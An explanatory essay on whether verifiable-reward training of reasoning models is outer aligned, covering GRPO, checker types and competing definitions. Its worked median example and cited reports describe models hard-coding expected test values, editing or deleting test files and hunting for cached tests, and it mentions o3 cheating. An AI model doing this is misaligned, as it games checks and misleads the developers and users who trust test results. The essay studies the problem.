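# Are verifiable rewards in reasoning-model training outer aligned?

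## What are verifiable rewards, and what does outer alignment mean?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a computer program grades the model's answers. The model attempts a problem, usually in mathematics or programming. The program checks the attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more common. Developers use RLVR mainly for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models trained successfully with the method. The rest of the industry soon adopted it.

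Outer alignment is a term from AI alignment research, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Roughly, a training objective is outer aligned if a model that did as well as possible on it would be one its designers wanted. It is easy to overlook whether a verifiable reward meets this standard, because the reward looks so much like the task itself. For example, the answer to a sum is right or wrong, and a program passes or fails its tests.

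### The training loop

In each round of RLVR, the developers give the model a prompt, such as a competition problem. The model in training is called the policy when it is seen as a rule for choosing outputs. It writes several solutions, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A program called the checker gives each solution a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the solutions that got a 1 more likely and those that got a 0 less likely, and moves on to the next prompt.

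*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run of this kind. DeepSeek trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 solutions per question, or about 5.3 million graded solutions in total. During training, its accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

How hard the algorithm pushes on each solution is a matter of simple arithmetic. R1's developers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, introduced. GRPO grades on a curve. It compares each solution with the others in its group and computes a number called the advantage:

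advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. A passing solution therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a failing one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero because the two large positive ones balance the six smaller negative ones.

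The algorithm applies a solution's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so muddled working in a solution that passes gets the same +1.73 as the decisive step. To prevent abrupt changes in the policy, a clipping rule limits how much the objective can improve from changing a token's probability in one update, and a penalty, weighted by β, grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model. The full objective is the average reward over the training prompts minus that penalty. However, Lambert notes in the 2026 lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* that developers training on single-turn mathematics usually set β to zero, which removes the penalty.

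Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what the formula does for 0/1 rewards. If a share p of the solutions passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure has −√(p/(1−p)). Training therefore reinforces rare passes strongly and punishes rare failures strongly. With one pass in eight, the pass gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38; with seven passes in eight, each pass gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers keep only the problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

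Mroueh also proved that, under idealized assumptions, repeated rounds of GRPO raise the policy's pass rate above its starting level. The proof's only assumption about the reward is that it is always 0 or 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude from this in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

### Three kinds of checker

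The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report Lambert co-wrote on a family of open language models. The team kept the usual set-up for reinforcement learning on language models but replaced the learned reward model with a checking function. Lambert recalls that they first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. That name fits poorly because many tasks have no single true answer to compare with. For example, a programmer can write a correct program in countless ways, so the trainer uses a function to test it.

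Answer matching is the simplest checker and the usual one in mathematics. The model is instructed to put its final answer in a box, a short search pattern extracts the contents, and the checker compares them with a reference answer. In Lambert's example, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and the reward is 1 if the extracted answer equals 77. Nothing outside the box affects the result. DeepSeek trained R1 this way on 26,000 mathematics questions and left out questions that require a proof, because written proofs are hard to verify.

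In programming, the checker runs the model's code. A unit test calls a function with a known input and compares the result with the known output. For example, a function for Fibonacci numbers should return 55 when given 10. Usually the reward is 1 only if every test passes, though some developers give partial credit. R1's training data included 17,000 programming-contest questions with hidden test cases, and 8,000 bugs from real software projects, which the model had to fix so that the code passed all the unit tests. DeepSeek could not obtain the original tests for one set of contest problems, so its researchers had a language model generate candidate tests, used correct submissions to remove the invalid ones, and kept tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

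Proof checking is the strictest of the three. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program checks every step. Google DeepMind (2024) used reinforcement learning in Lean to train AlphaProof, part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The simplest reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the whole proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines this reward with smaller ones for the individual steps that Lean accepts.

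Programs can check simpler things too. Half of the 29,946 training prompts in *Tulu 3* included formal constraints on the answer, which a short function can test. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for keeping its reasoning between designated tags, and gave this reward the same weight as the one for accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists database lookups for factual questions and win-or-loss results in games.

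All these checkers replace the reward model used in an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. In the standard version, the reward model gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would choose one over the other. Developers then train the policy to earn high scores. This method suits requests such as explaining opportunity cost, another of Lambert's examples, where a good response is clear, accurate and complete but no answer key can check it. However, the score is an estimate of human judgement, and the estimate may be poor for responses unlike any that people compared. Unit tests don't require such an estimate, and anyone can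 read three tests and know exactly what earns the reward.

Real training runs mix verifiable rewards with reward models. The second stage of R1's reinforcement learning used checkers for reasoning problems and reward models for helpfulness and safety. Lambert says the clean distinction between the methods is for teaching and is rare in practice. Conclusions about verifiable rewards therefore apply to only one part of a released model's training.

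### What a checker can get wrong

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The checker is three tests in a file beside the code. The tests require the function to return 2 for [3, 1, 2], 7 for [7], and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2].

Here are three solutions. One sorts the list and returns the middle number, or the average of the two middle numbers when the length is even. Another never computes a median at all:

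```
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if xs == [7]: return 7
    return 2.5
```

The last one leaves the function useless and edits the test file so every test passes whatever the function returns. All three solutions get reward 1. If they are the only solutions that pass in a group of eight, each has an advantage of +1.29, and GRPO reinforces the lookup table and the tampering as strongly as the working function.

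The lookup table works only if the model can see or guess the tests, and the tampering requires permission to change files, which a model often has when it works as an agent on a real code base. Anthropic described both tricks in February 2025 in the system card (the safety and testing document that accompanies a release) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a passage that *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* reproduces, the company reports that the model occasionally returned the expected test values directly, and in some cases changed the tests to match its code. Anthropic observed this while evaluating the model, so the passage does not establish what the model's training had rewarded.

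A wrong solution that the checker accepts is a false positive, and a right solution that it rejects is a false negative. The lookup table and the tampering are false positives. Gupta and Joshi give an example of a false negative, in which a checker that compares text rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". A checker can make one kind of error often and the other rarely. Gupta and Joshi measure the two separately, with the false-positive rate as the share of wrong solutions that get a 1 and the false-negative rate as the share of right solutions that get a 0.

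The two bad median solutions also need different fixes. Three tests can't distinguish a median function from a lookup table, but a fourth test hidden from the model would. Adding tests doesn't help if the model can rewrite the test file.

To count errors of either kind, someone has to choose a standard of correctness outside the checker. Gupta and Joshi observe that the usual standard is a correct final answer. By that standard, a student-like solution that makes two mistakes but still reaches the correct answer, 77, is right. If the designers wanted valid reasoning, the same solution is a false positive. What counts as reward hacking also depends on what the designers wanted, since the term is the general name for getting high reward in training in a way they did not want.

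### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the objective that developers train a system on and the goal they have in mind. The inner alignment problem is that the trained system may score well on that objective in training while pursuing a different goal that was only correlated with it during training.

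Their example is an agent in a maze that earns reward for reaching a door. In training, all the doors happen to be red. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it may head for a door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. Reaching a door was the right thing to reward throughout, but the training mazes gave the agent no reason to learn to seek doors rather than red things.

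*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines outer alignment more exactly. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned. Hubinger uses "perfect training" to mean that the model does as well as the objective allows on everything it ever encounters. In reinforcement learning, this means the model follows the best possible policy in the environment it actually experiences. The definition therefore excludes failures caused by too little data or a weak training algorithm, and concerns only the objective.

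An agent is "intent aligned" if a mistake-free agent pursuing the same goal would do nothing that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. The goal is inferred from the agent's behaviour. Intent alignment therefore depends on the agent's goal and not its competence, so a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes can still qualify. Hubinger's clear example of an outer alignment failure is a model trained to maximize the number of paperclips. Unlimited data would not help, because the objective itself is wrong.

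The definition is demanding because it requires every optimal model to be intent aligned. On the median task, a model that always writes lookup tables scores as well as one that writes real functions. Both are optimal, and adding more tasks of the same sort, each with three visible tests, would never make their scores differ. It is less obvious whether the lookup-table model fails to be intent aligned, and researchers disagree about how the definition applies to this kind of training.

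Inner alignment has a narrow sense and a broad one. The narrow sense applies only to what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on some goal represented inside it. Such a model is inner aligned if perfect pursuit of that goal would be acceptable by the standard of the training objective. In the broad sense, inner alignment fails whenever a model's abilities carry over to new situations but the intended goal does not, whether or not the model performs such a search. Hubinger's 2020 scheme treats this broader problem separately, as objective robustness. Usage has since loosened, including Hubinger's own. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalize in misaligned ways. The broad sense is more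 practical for reasoning models because researchers can look for such failures in behaviour without first determining what kind of computation the network performs.

Suppose the developers of the median task fix their checker. They write enough hidden tests to catch any wrong function and put them where the model cannot reach them, so only functions that correctly compute the median earn a 1. A model trained against this checker may have acquired a disposition to write correct functions or a disposition to write whatever a grader will accept. Its training would not distinguish the two, just as the mazes did not distinguish doors from red things. What the model does on later tasks, with weaker checkers or none, depends on which disposition it acquired, and that is a question of generalization.

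## Why might a checker be a nearly correct objective?

Once the developers have repaired the median checker, they no longer have to worry about what they are rewarding, only about what the model has learned from it. An optimist about verifiable rewards thinks that much of RLVR is already close to this position. The argument runs as follows:

1. The task has a fact of the matter. A number either is the sum of the primes below 20 or it isn't.
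2. The checker tracks that fact. It passes right solutions and fails wrong ones, with few mistakes.
3. The checker is a fixed program. It is not a learned approximation of human judgement, so it does not become less accurate as training pushes the policy towards unusual outputs.
4. Therefore, more optimization against the checker produces more task success.
5. Therefore, the alignment problem that remains is how the model's dispositions generalize.

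Few people hold all of these claims. The first four come mostly from researchers who are explaining why reasoning models became so capable and who don't go on to make the last one. The last claim, that only generalization is left to worry about, is the only one about alignment. It requires a checker that is right almost without exception, whereas a checker that is right most of the time can explain the rise in ability.

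### Tasks with a right answer

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The essay lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check correlates tightly with the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Agreement and tight correlation correspond to the first two premises. The other three affect how fast a model learns but have little effect on whether it learns the right thing.

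One of Wei's examples supports the optimist's case well. AlphaEvolve, a guess-and-check system from Google, worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can confirm that the small hexagons don't overlap and all lie inside the large one, then measure the large one. Nobody has to know the best answer in advance, and there is little else anyone could want from a solution. Wei points out that even generalization doesn't matter here, because people want the packing itself.

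Many tasks become easy to check only after someone has done preparatory work. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a good set of tests lets a grader check code without reading it.

Another of Wei's examples is less convincing. Wei claims that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that the photos load but not whether the site stores passwords safely, and anyone who commissioned the site would expect both. There is presumably a fact about whether the site is secure, but the quick check doesn't test for it.

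Sholto Douglas, who was working on scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic, defends the second premise in a modest form. Asked by Dwarkesh Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025) to explain the feedback loop behind recent progress, Douglas said that people are poor judges of which answer is better, partly because they favour long ones, and that training needs a truer signal of correctness. Douglas said that answers to maths problems and passing unit tests provide a very clean signal, but added that models hack these too. They write the tests' expected values into their code, and if they can find the tests in Python's cached files, they try to use them. Douglas concluded that such signals are imperfect but "much closer".

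### Fixed programs and learned judges

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team used fixed programs instead of neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found neural reward models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training process.

As a policy trains against a fixed reward model, its outputs can drift away from the kinds of response that the reward model scores reliably. Training favours whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake, so the policy tends to move towards the reward model's errors. An answer matcher, by contrast, scores strange responses the same way as ordinary ones, however long the policy has trained.

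Being fixed protects a checker only against this kind of failure. The three visible tests for the median function were also fixed, but a lookup table still passed them.

DeepSeek's own training runs suggest that the contrast between rule-based and preference-based rewards matters in practice. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for all of its 10,400 steps, and its performance still jumped at about step 8,200, when the team raised the limit on response length. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. The last stage of R1's reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and the team used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because it found that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking. The team documents this problem in an appendix, where the score from the helpfulness reward model climbs while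 performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls.

DeepSeek took some care in building that reward model, which it trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear preference. The team also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones.

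This comparison was not controlled, however, because R1-Zero and R1 had different training histories. The helpfulness reward model had also learned only from non-reasoning questions, so the fall on Codeforces might partly reflect the model losing one skill while it was trained on another. A better test would train the same model on the same maths problems, once with an answer matcher and once with a reward model. But Lambert notes that RLHF and RLVR use the same algorithms, which makes the reward a plausible cause when one kind of training breaks down sooner.

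The gains from rule-based rewards are harder to explain away. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing would almost never work. DeepSeek drew its math training prompts only from competitions held before 2023, and R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, held after its base model's data cutoff. Whatever else it rewarded, the answer matcher made the model much better at finding correct answers to new problems.

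Karpathy (2025) makes the boldest claim for the method, writing in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that RLVR uses "objective (non-gameable)" reward functions, which allow much longer optimization than the short fine-tuning and RLHF stages that came before. He credits most of the year's progress in capability to this new stage. Models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement learning runs became much longer.

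Karpathy puts "non-gameable" in brackets and doesn't argue for it. The term is literally false, since Douglas had already described how models game unit tests. Still, laboratories could plausibly train against checkers for a long time before gaming outweighed the gains.

The same review describes a loss of trust in benchmarks. Benchmarks are nearly always verifiable, so laboratories can build training tasks that closely resemble them. Scores can then rise without a matching rise in general ability. This can happen even when the checkers are correct and the model really solves the problems, because further optimization then mainly improves performance on tasks like those in training.

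Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, writes that most set-ups for maths and code do without a reward model "because the models are robust to over-optimization in these domains". Over-optimization means training a policy so hard on an imperfect measure that its score keeps rising while what the measure was meant to track gets worse. RLVR provides plenty of opportunity for this, since a run can, according to Lambert, go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, compared with once or twice in ordinary instruction tuning.

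Such robustness may arise because the checker has few mistakes to exploit or because the policy hasn't found them. As an example of the second, models in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks. Only the first reason supports the claim that the checker is a nearly correct objective, since a more capable model trained against the same checker might find mistakes that the earlier policy missed.

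Without a checker, reward hacking is also harder to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which a model grades responses against a list of criteria. It evaluated the trained policy with a panel of three frontier models from different families, to avoid relying on any single judge. In maths, researchers can use fresh problems with an answer key.

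### When ground truth is missing

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger describes outer alignment more loosely than the 2020 definition does, as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than oneself. He argues that this is hard because the overseers cannot obtain ground truth. When a person can read a transcript and tell whether something is wrong, developers can fix the fault and check again. But a system smarter than its overseers may do things too complex for them to follow, with faults too subtle for them to catch. Hubinger thought this had not really happened yet, since people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly.

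Some tasks avoid this difficulty. Finding the factors of a number with several hundred digits may be far beyond any human overseer, but a very simple program can multiply the proposed factors and compare the result with the original. The program can be much less capable than the model, and its check stays just as reliable as the model improves. If outer alignment is hard because ground truth is missing, it should be much easier wherever a program can compute the ground truth. Mathematical proof seems to be the extreme case, because a program can check every step.

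Hubinger does not draw this conclusion, and his own account contains reasons not to. His ground truth is whether a transcript is problematic. Multiplying the factors shows that they are right, but not how the model found them. For example, the model might have broken into someone else's computers to get more processing power.

Hubinger also writes that reward hacking in production training environments has led to serious misalignment. He classifies this as an inner alignment problem, along with his larger worry about training on long-horizon tasks. But reward hacking is possible only when the reward favors behavior the designers did not want. His account therefore assumes that real training rewards are flawed, even though he thinks the danger lies in how models generalize from them.

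*The Best Way to Align an LLM* reports that some people believe outer alignment is solved in theory and inner alignment is the hard part. Their view is based on value learning, the proposal that an AI should learn what people value instead of receiving a hand-written goal. It has spread as researchers have found that language models know a lot about human values. This doesn't support the claim that a checker is a nearly correct objective, because a program that checks a factorization by multiplying the factors contains no knowledge of human values.

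### Accuracy under optimization

Critics tend to see checkers and reward models as differing only in degree. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats RLVR as training on a proxy, just like reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. It argues that reward hacking arises because the reward compresses a rich objective into a simple signal, optimization amplifies the resulting errors, and the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other. A fixed program doesn't adapt to the policy, but its reward still compresses the objective, and optimization still amplifies the errors.

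Beren Millidge's essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) is more pessimistic. Millidge calls a checker a very crude heuristic because it rewards an honest derivation and a stolen answer key equally. He argues that almost no non-trivial reward is perfectly specified. Even a reward for winning at Go depends on a computer that the player could in theory tamper with. An ordinary Go program may never find that route during training, but an agent trained to break into computer systems could easily find it. Stronger optimization finds more of these routes because it searches more widely. Millidge allows that the theoretical limit may be very far away, and that better-designed systems could achieve a lot in the meantime.

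The optimistic argument therefore depends most on the premise that the checker correctly judges whether a solution is right. It needs a stronger version of that premise than it first seems to, because a checker's accuracy depends on which solutions it checks, and training changes those solutions.

Suppose a checker's only flaw is that it accepts wrong solutions that use a certain trick, and the policy uses that trick in one solution out of 1,000. The checker then judges 99.9% of solutions correctly. If the policy solves a problem properly 40% of the time, only one in 401 accepted solutions uses the trick, so training mostly reinforces correct solutions. On a harder problem, which the policy solves properly once in 1,000 attempts, the checker is still 99.9% accurate, but half the solutions it accepts use the trick, and GRPO reinforces them as strongly as the correct ones.

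Many developers leave out problems with very low pass rates, which removes such cases at first. That protection fails if the policy learns the trick on other problems and starts to use it widely, because the hard problem's pass rate then rises into the range that developers keep. The checker therefore needs a low error rate both on the solutions a model writes today and on those it writes after thousands of training steps that favour whatever passes.

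## Does the verdict depend on the definition of outer alignment?

A checker is nearly correct if it misjudges few of the solutions a policy writes. Whether it can also be nearly outer aligned depends on the definition. Under Hubinger's 2020 definition it can't, because the objective fails if even one bad policy earns full reward. Other researchers count how often the reward goes to the wrong behaviour, and some think it's a bad question.

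### One bad optimal policy

On the median task with three visible tests, a policy that always writes lookup tables is optimal. Whether it is intent aligned depends on the goal one infers from its behaviour, which is most naturally to pass the tests. An agent that pursued this goal without mistakes would give users functions that don't work, and would edit the test file whenever that was easier. People would judge both to be bad, so the checker is not outer aligned, even though other optimal policies write working functions and training might never produce the bad one.

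When Hubinger published the definition, readers objected that perhaps no objective could satisfy it. A model only ever receives a finite number of inputs, so a model that has memorized the right answers to all of them is optimal under any objective. Memorizing answers doesn't seem like an aligned goal, and if it never is one, no objective meets the definition. Hubinger replied that an optimal model must give the best answer to every input it ever receives, during and after training. This excludes a model that has memorized only the training set, but one reader pointed out that the total number of inputs is still finite.

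The reply works fairly well for answer matching. A policy that has memorized the answers to 26,000 maths questions will fail on new ones, and with an unlimited supply of questions it would have to learn to solve them. For unit tests, the meaning of unlimited data is less clear. It could mean unlimited tasks, each with its own short list of visible tests, in which case hard-coding would remain optimal. Or it could mean unlimited tests for every task. A lookup table that passed all of those would return the right median for every list, so it would be a correct solution.

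Lambert's Fibonacci example has three assertions, for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns its input when the input is below 2, and returns 55 otherwise, passes all three. If the assertions are the objective, then the objective is flawed and this is an outer alignment failure. But the assertions could also be a small sample from a larger objective, which is to match the Fibonacci sequence everywhere. In that case the developers chose a good objective but collected too little data, and the lack of data caused a generalization failure. Treating the tests as the objective fits RLVR better, since the training algorithm never receives anything else.

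Policies find such solutions in practice. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studied tasks in which a model must work out a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR listed the label of each train instead, and the checker accepted the lists.

Hubinger also concedes that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment then starts to break down. Released models are usually in this situation. A user who asks for a function that computes a median seldom supplies tests, and without tests the training reward is undefined.

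*“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* uses a rival definition, under which a policy is optimal if it gets the highest expected reward on the training distribution. When a trained policy misbehaves because it contains a malicious optimizer, the failure is one of outer alignment if the policy was optimal in training, because the objective allowed it. If the policy wasn't optimal, the training algorithm failed to find one that was.

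This rival definition changes the verdict on the repaired median checker, whose hidden tests accept only working functions. A policy that writes whatever a grader accepts is optimal under that checker. If the policy later cheats on a task with weaker tests, the rival definition counts the cheating as an outer failure. Hubinger's definition does not, because it covers the reward function and ignores the choice of training tasks. The optimist's conclusion that a correct checker leaves only generalization to worry about therefore depends on a definition like Hubinger's. Google DeepMind (2020) also uses a broader notion, which includes the choice of training environment in specifying a task.

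### Counting wrongly rewarded behaviour

In *steve2152's Shortform*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents, defines outer and inner failures without referring to optimal policies. A failure is outer if the system is rewarded for doing the wrong thing or punished for doing the right thing. It is inner if the system does the right thing for the wrong reasons and is rewarded, or does the wrong thing for the right reasons and is punished. His example of an outer failure, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, is an agent that earns a reward for passing unit tests by replacing the tests with `return True`.

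A checker's outer failures in this sense are its false positives and false negatives, which researchers can count. Byrnes writes that when such failures are rare or absent, the reward represents the designer's intention about as well as any reward based on outward behaviour could. Outer alignment then depends on how often the checker errs, so it makes sense to call a checker nearly correct.

However, the count depends on the training run as well as the checker. The three visible tests cause no outer failures of that kind if the policy never writes a lookup table, but many if it writes one in half of its attempts. A checker can therefore become misaligned in Byrnes's sense during training, even if its code stays the same. Hubinger's verdict would not change, because his definition covers policies that training never reaches.

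Byrnes devised this division for agents that judge their plans with a learned value function, which GRPO does not use. The concept of outer failure still applies easily to reasoning models, since it involves only behaviour and reward. Inner failures are harder to identify in a reasoning model because its written working is part of its output. The solution that reaches 77 through two mistakes is an inner failure if the developers see the working as scratch paper, and an outer failure if they see it as part of the answer.

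Specialists also find the categories hard to apply. *Pop quiz* describes asking more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify two scenarios. Most called one outer misalignment and almost all called the other inner misalignment, even though it was the same scenario with more detail. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests classifying a failure by its main cause. The failure is outer if that cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner if it was the way the network tends to generalize.

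*More examples of goal misgeneralization* uses a different test, asking how the graders would have scored the behaviour the designers wanted. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human ratings, would give advice on how to rob a grocery store. If the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, the model misgeneralized; otherwise, the ratings were at fault. The team behind InstructGPT guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another, which leaves the case undecided. The question is easier to settle for checkers, because anyone who still has the tests can run a lookup table and a working function through them and see what reward each would have earned.

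### What the reward should match

These definitions leave open what counts as "the right thing". A reward might match the task as written, the task as its author intended it, or everything the author wants from the model's behavior.

The written median task is to return the median of a list of numbers. A function can do this by sorting the caller's list in place and reading off the middle. It returns the right number but also reorders the caller's data, which most people who asked for a median would consider a bug. Hidden tests that compare only return values would accept it. The task's author also has wishes that have little to do with medians, such as that the model not delete someone's files to free up memory or report that it ran tests when it didn't.

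*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* shows how mixing up these targets leads to disputes. Suppose a question-answering system gets a reward for correct answers and a penalty for incorrect ones, and it kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. People can reasonably disagree about whether the reward was at fault. It seems right for the narrow task of answering questions, but it looks deficient when compared with everything people want, because a penalty for kidnapping would have prevented this.

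Optimists about checkers are mostly thinking of the task as written, or at most as its author intended it. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment covers the model's behavior as a whole. A checker that accepts every correct median function and rejects everything else can therefore satisfy the optimists and still fail Hubinger's definition.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They compare a proxy reward, which the developers train on, with the true reward, which measures what they want. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

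J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

Suppose a policy can produce only two outcomes on the median task. It writes a working function with probability p, and otherwise a function that crashes. The checker gives a reward of 1 for a working function and 0 for a crash, so the proxy return is p. If a working function is really worth 10 to the developers and a crash is worth 0, the true return is 10p. Both returns increase with p, so the checker ranks every policy correctly and is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards that rank policies the same way equivalent.

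Now add the lookup table as a third outcome. The checker pays 1 for it, and it is worth 1 to the developers, who at least get some code to start from. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Working function 99% of the time, crash 1% | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| Lookup table every time | 1 | 1 |

Switching to lookup tables raises the proxy return by 0.01 and destroys about nine-tenths of the true value. The checker scores a lookup table and a working function equally. Because policies can mix outcomes in any proportion, equal scores are enough for a policy to raise the proxy return while lowering the true value.

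This is an instance of a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Among all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The same is true among only the policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, and both policies in the table are within 0.01 of that maximum. The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, where the weights are how often the policy takes that action in that situation.

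So a checker can't be nearly aligned on this definition either. The theorem does allow a checker that makes no mistakes to be aligned if task success is all the developers want, because such a checker is equivalent to the true reward, as in the two-outcome case. But if the true reward also covers conduct, even a perfect check of the task gives some different outcomes the same score, for instance a working function that the model wrote honestly and one that it stole. Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable as a proxy for broad human values, though they caution against drawing strong conclusions from their results.

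They also call their definition "arguably too strict". It includes cases where a policy does something wonderful but gets little reward, and these are mostly harmless. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy also may not lead to hacking, because training may never find the policies that exploit it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, defines a proxy reward as hackable if a policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the policy training started from. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from 2022. A checker passes more easily under it when the starting policy is weaker. On the median task, a starting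 policy that writes a working function 40% of the time and otherwise crashes has a true return of 4. Switching to lookup tables lowers this to 1, so the checker is hackable. If the starting policy succeeds only 5% of the time, its true return is 0.5, so switching to lookup tables counts as an improvement and the checker passes.

Optimists can avoid the theorem by restricting the set of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. If each policy always had to write the same kind of median function, there would be only three policies, and the three visible tests would not rank any pair of them in the wrong order. But this holds only if a lookup table is worth more than a crash, and developers may well prefer the crash because they would notice it.

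Language models sample their words at random, so a real policy isn't limited to three fixed choices. But developers can rule out some outcomes by hiding the tests and making the test file read-only. The remaining outcomes are close to the harmless case of working functions and failing ones. Hubinger's definition can accommodate this restriction. In *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, he agrees that an objective is, strictly speaking, outer aligned only relative to some class of models. He used the class of all functions, which he calls "obviously too large", because it made the definition fully general.

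Skalse and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion, that developers who optimize a reward must limit either the possible policies or the amount of optimization. But such limits may not hold as models improve. For example, a model that can't guess the hidden tests today might later learn what the people who write them usually check.

### Is the prompt the specification?

During training on the median task, the prompt asks for a median function, but the model is rewarded for passing three tests. A lookup table can earn that reward without doing what the prompt asks. After release, the model has only the prompt, and researchers disagree about what to call it if the model cheats then.

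Byrnes objected when people described lying and cheating by OpenAI's o3 as reward hacking, because the examples came from ordinary use, where there is no reward to hack. He allowed that o3 might have earned reward by cheating in training, but said nobody had shown this. Zach Stein-Perlman replied with a statement in which Anthropic attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of writing code for specific test cases to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Byrnes then became more sympathetic to the idea that reward hacking in training had caused o3's behaviour, but he still thought it wrong for a customer to say that the model "reward-hacked" a request.

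Rauno Arike suggested using "reward hacking" only for training and "specification gaming" when a model satisfies a prompt in an unintended way. Byrnes answered with an imaginary customer, Harry, who writes, "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." The model deletes the unit tests. Byrnes argued that if Harry's words are the specification, the model has failed to follow it rather than gamed it. Arike agreed, but said he would call it specification gaming if the prompt had asked the model to rewrite the code and get all the tests to pass, because deleting the tests does achieve that in a sense. Another participant, Kei, pointed out that people commonly use both terms for any behaviour that scores well on an evaluation in an undesired way, whether or not a reward is involved, and thought a word for this was useful.

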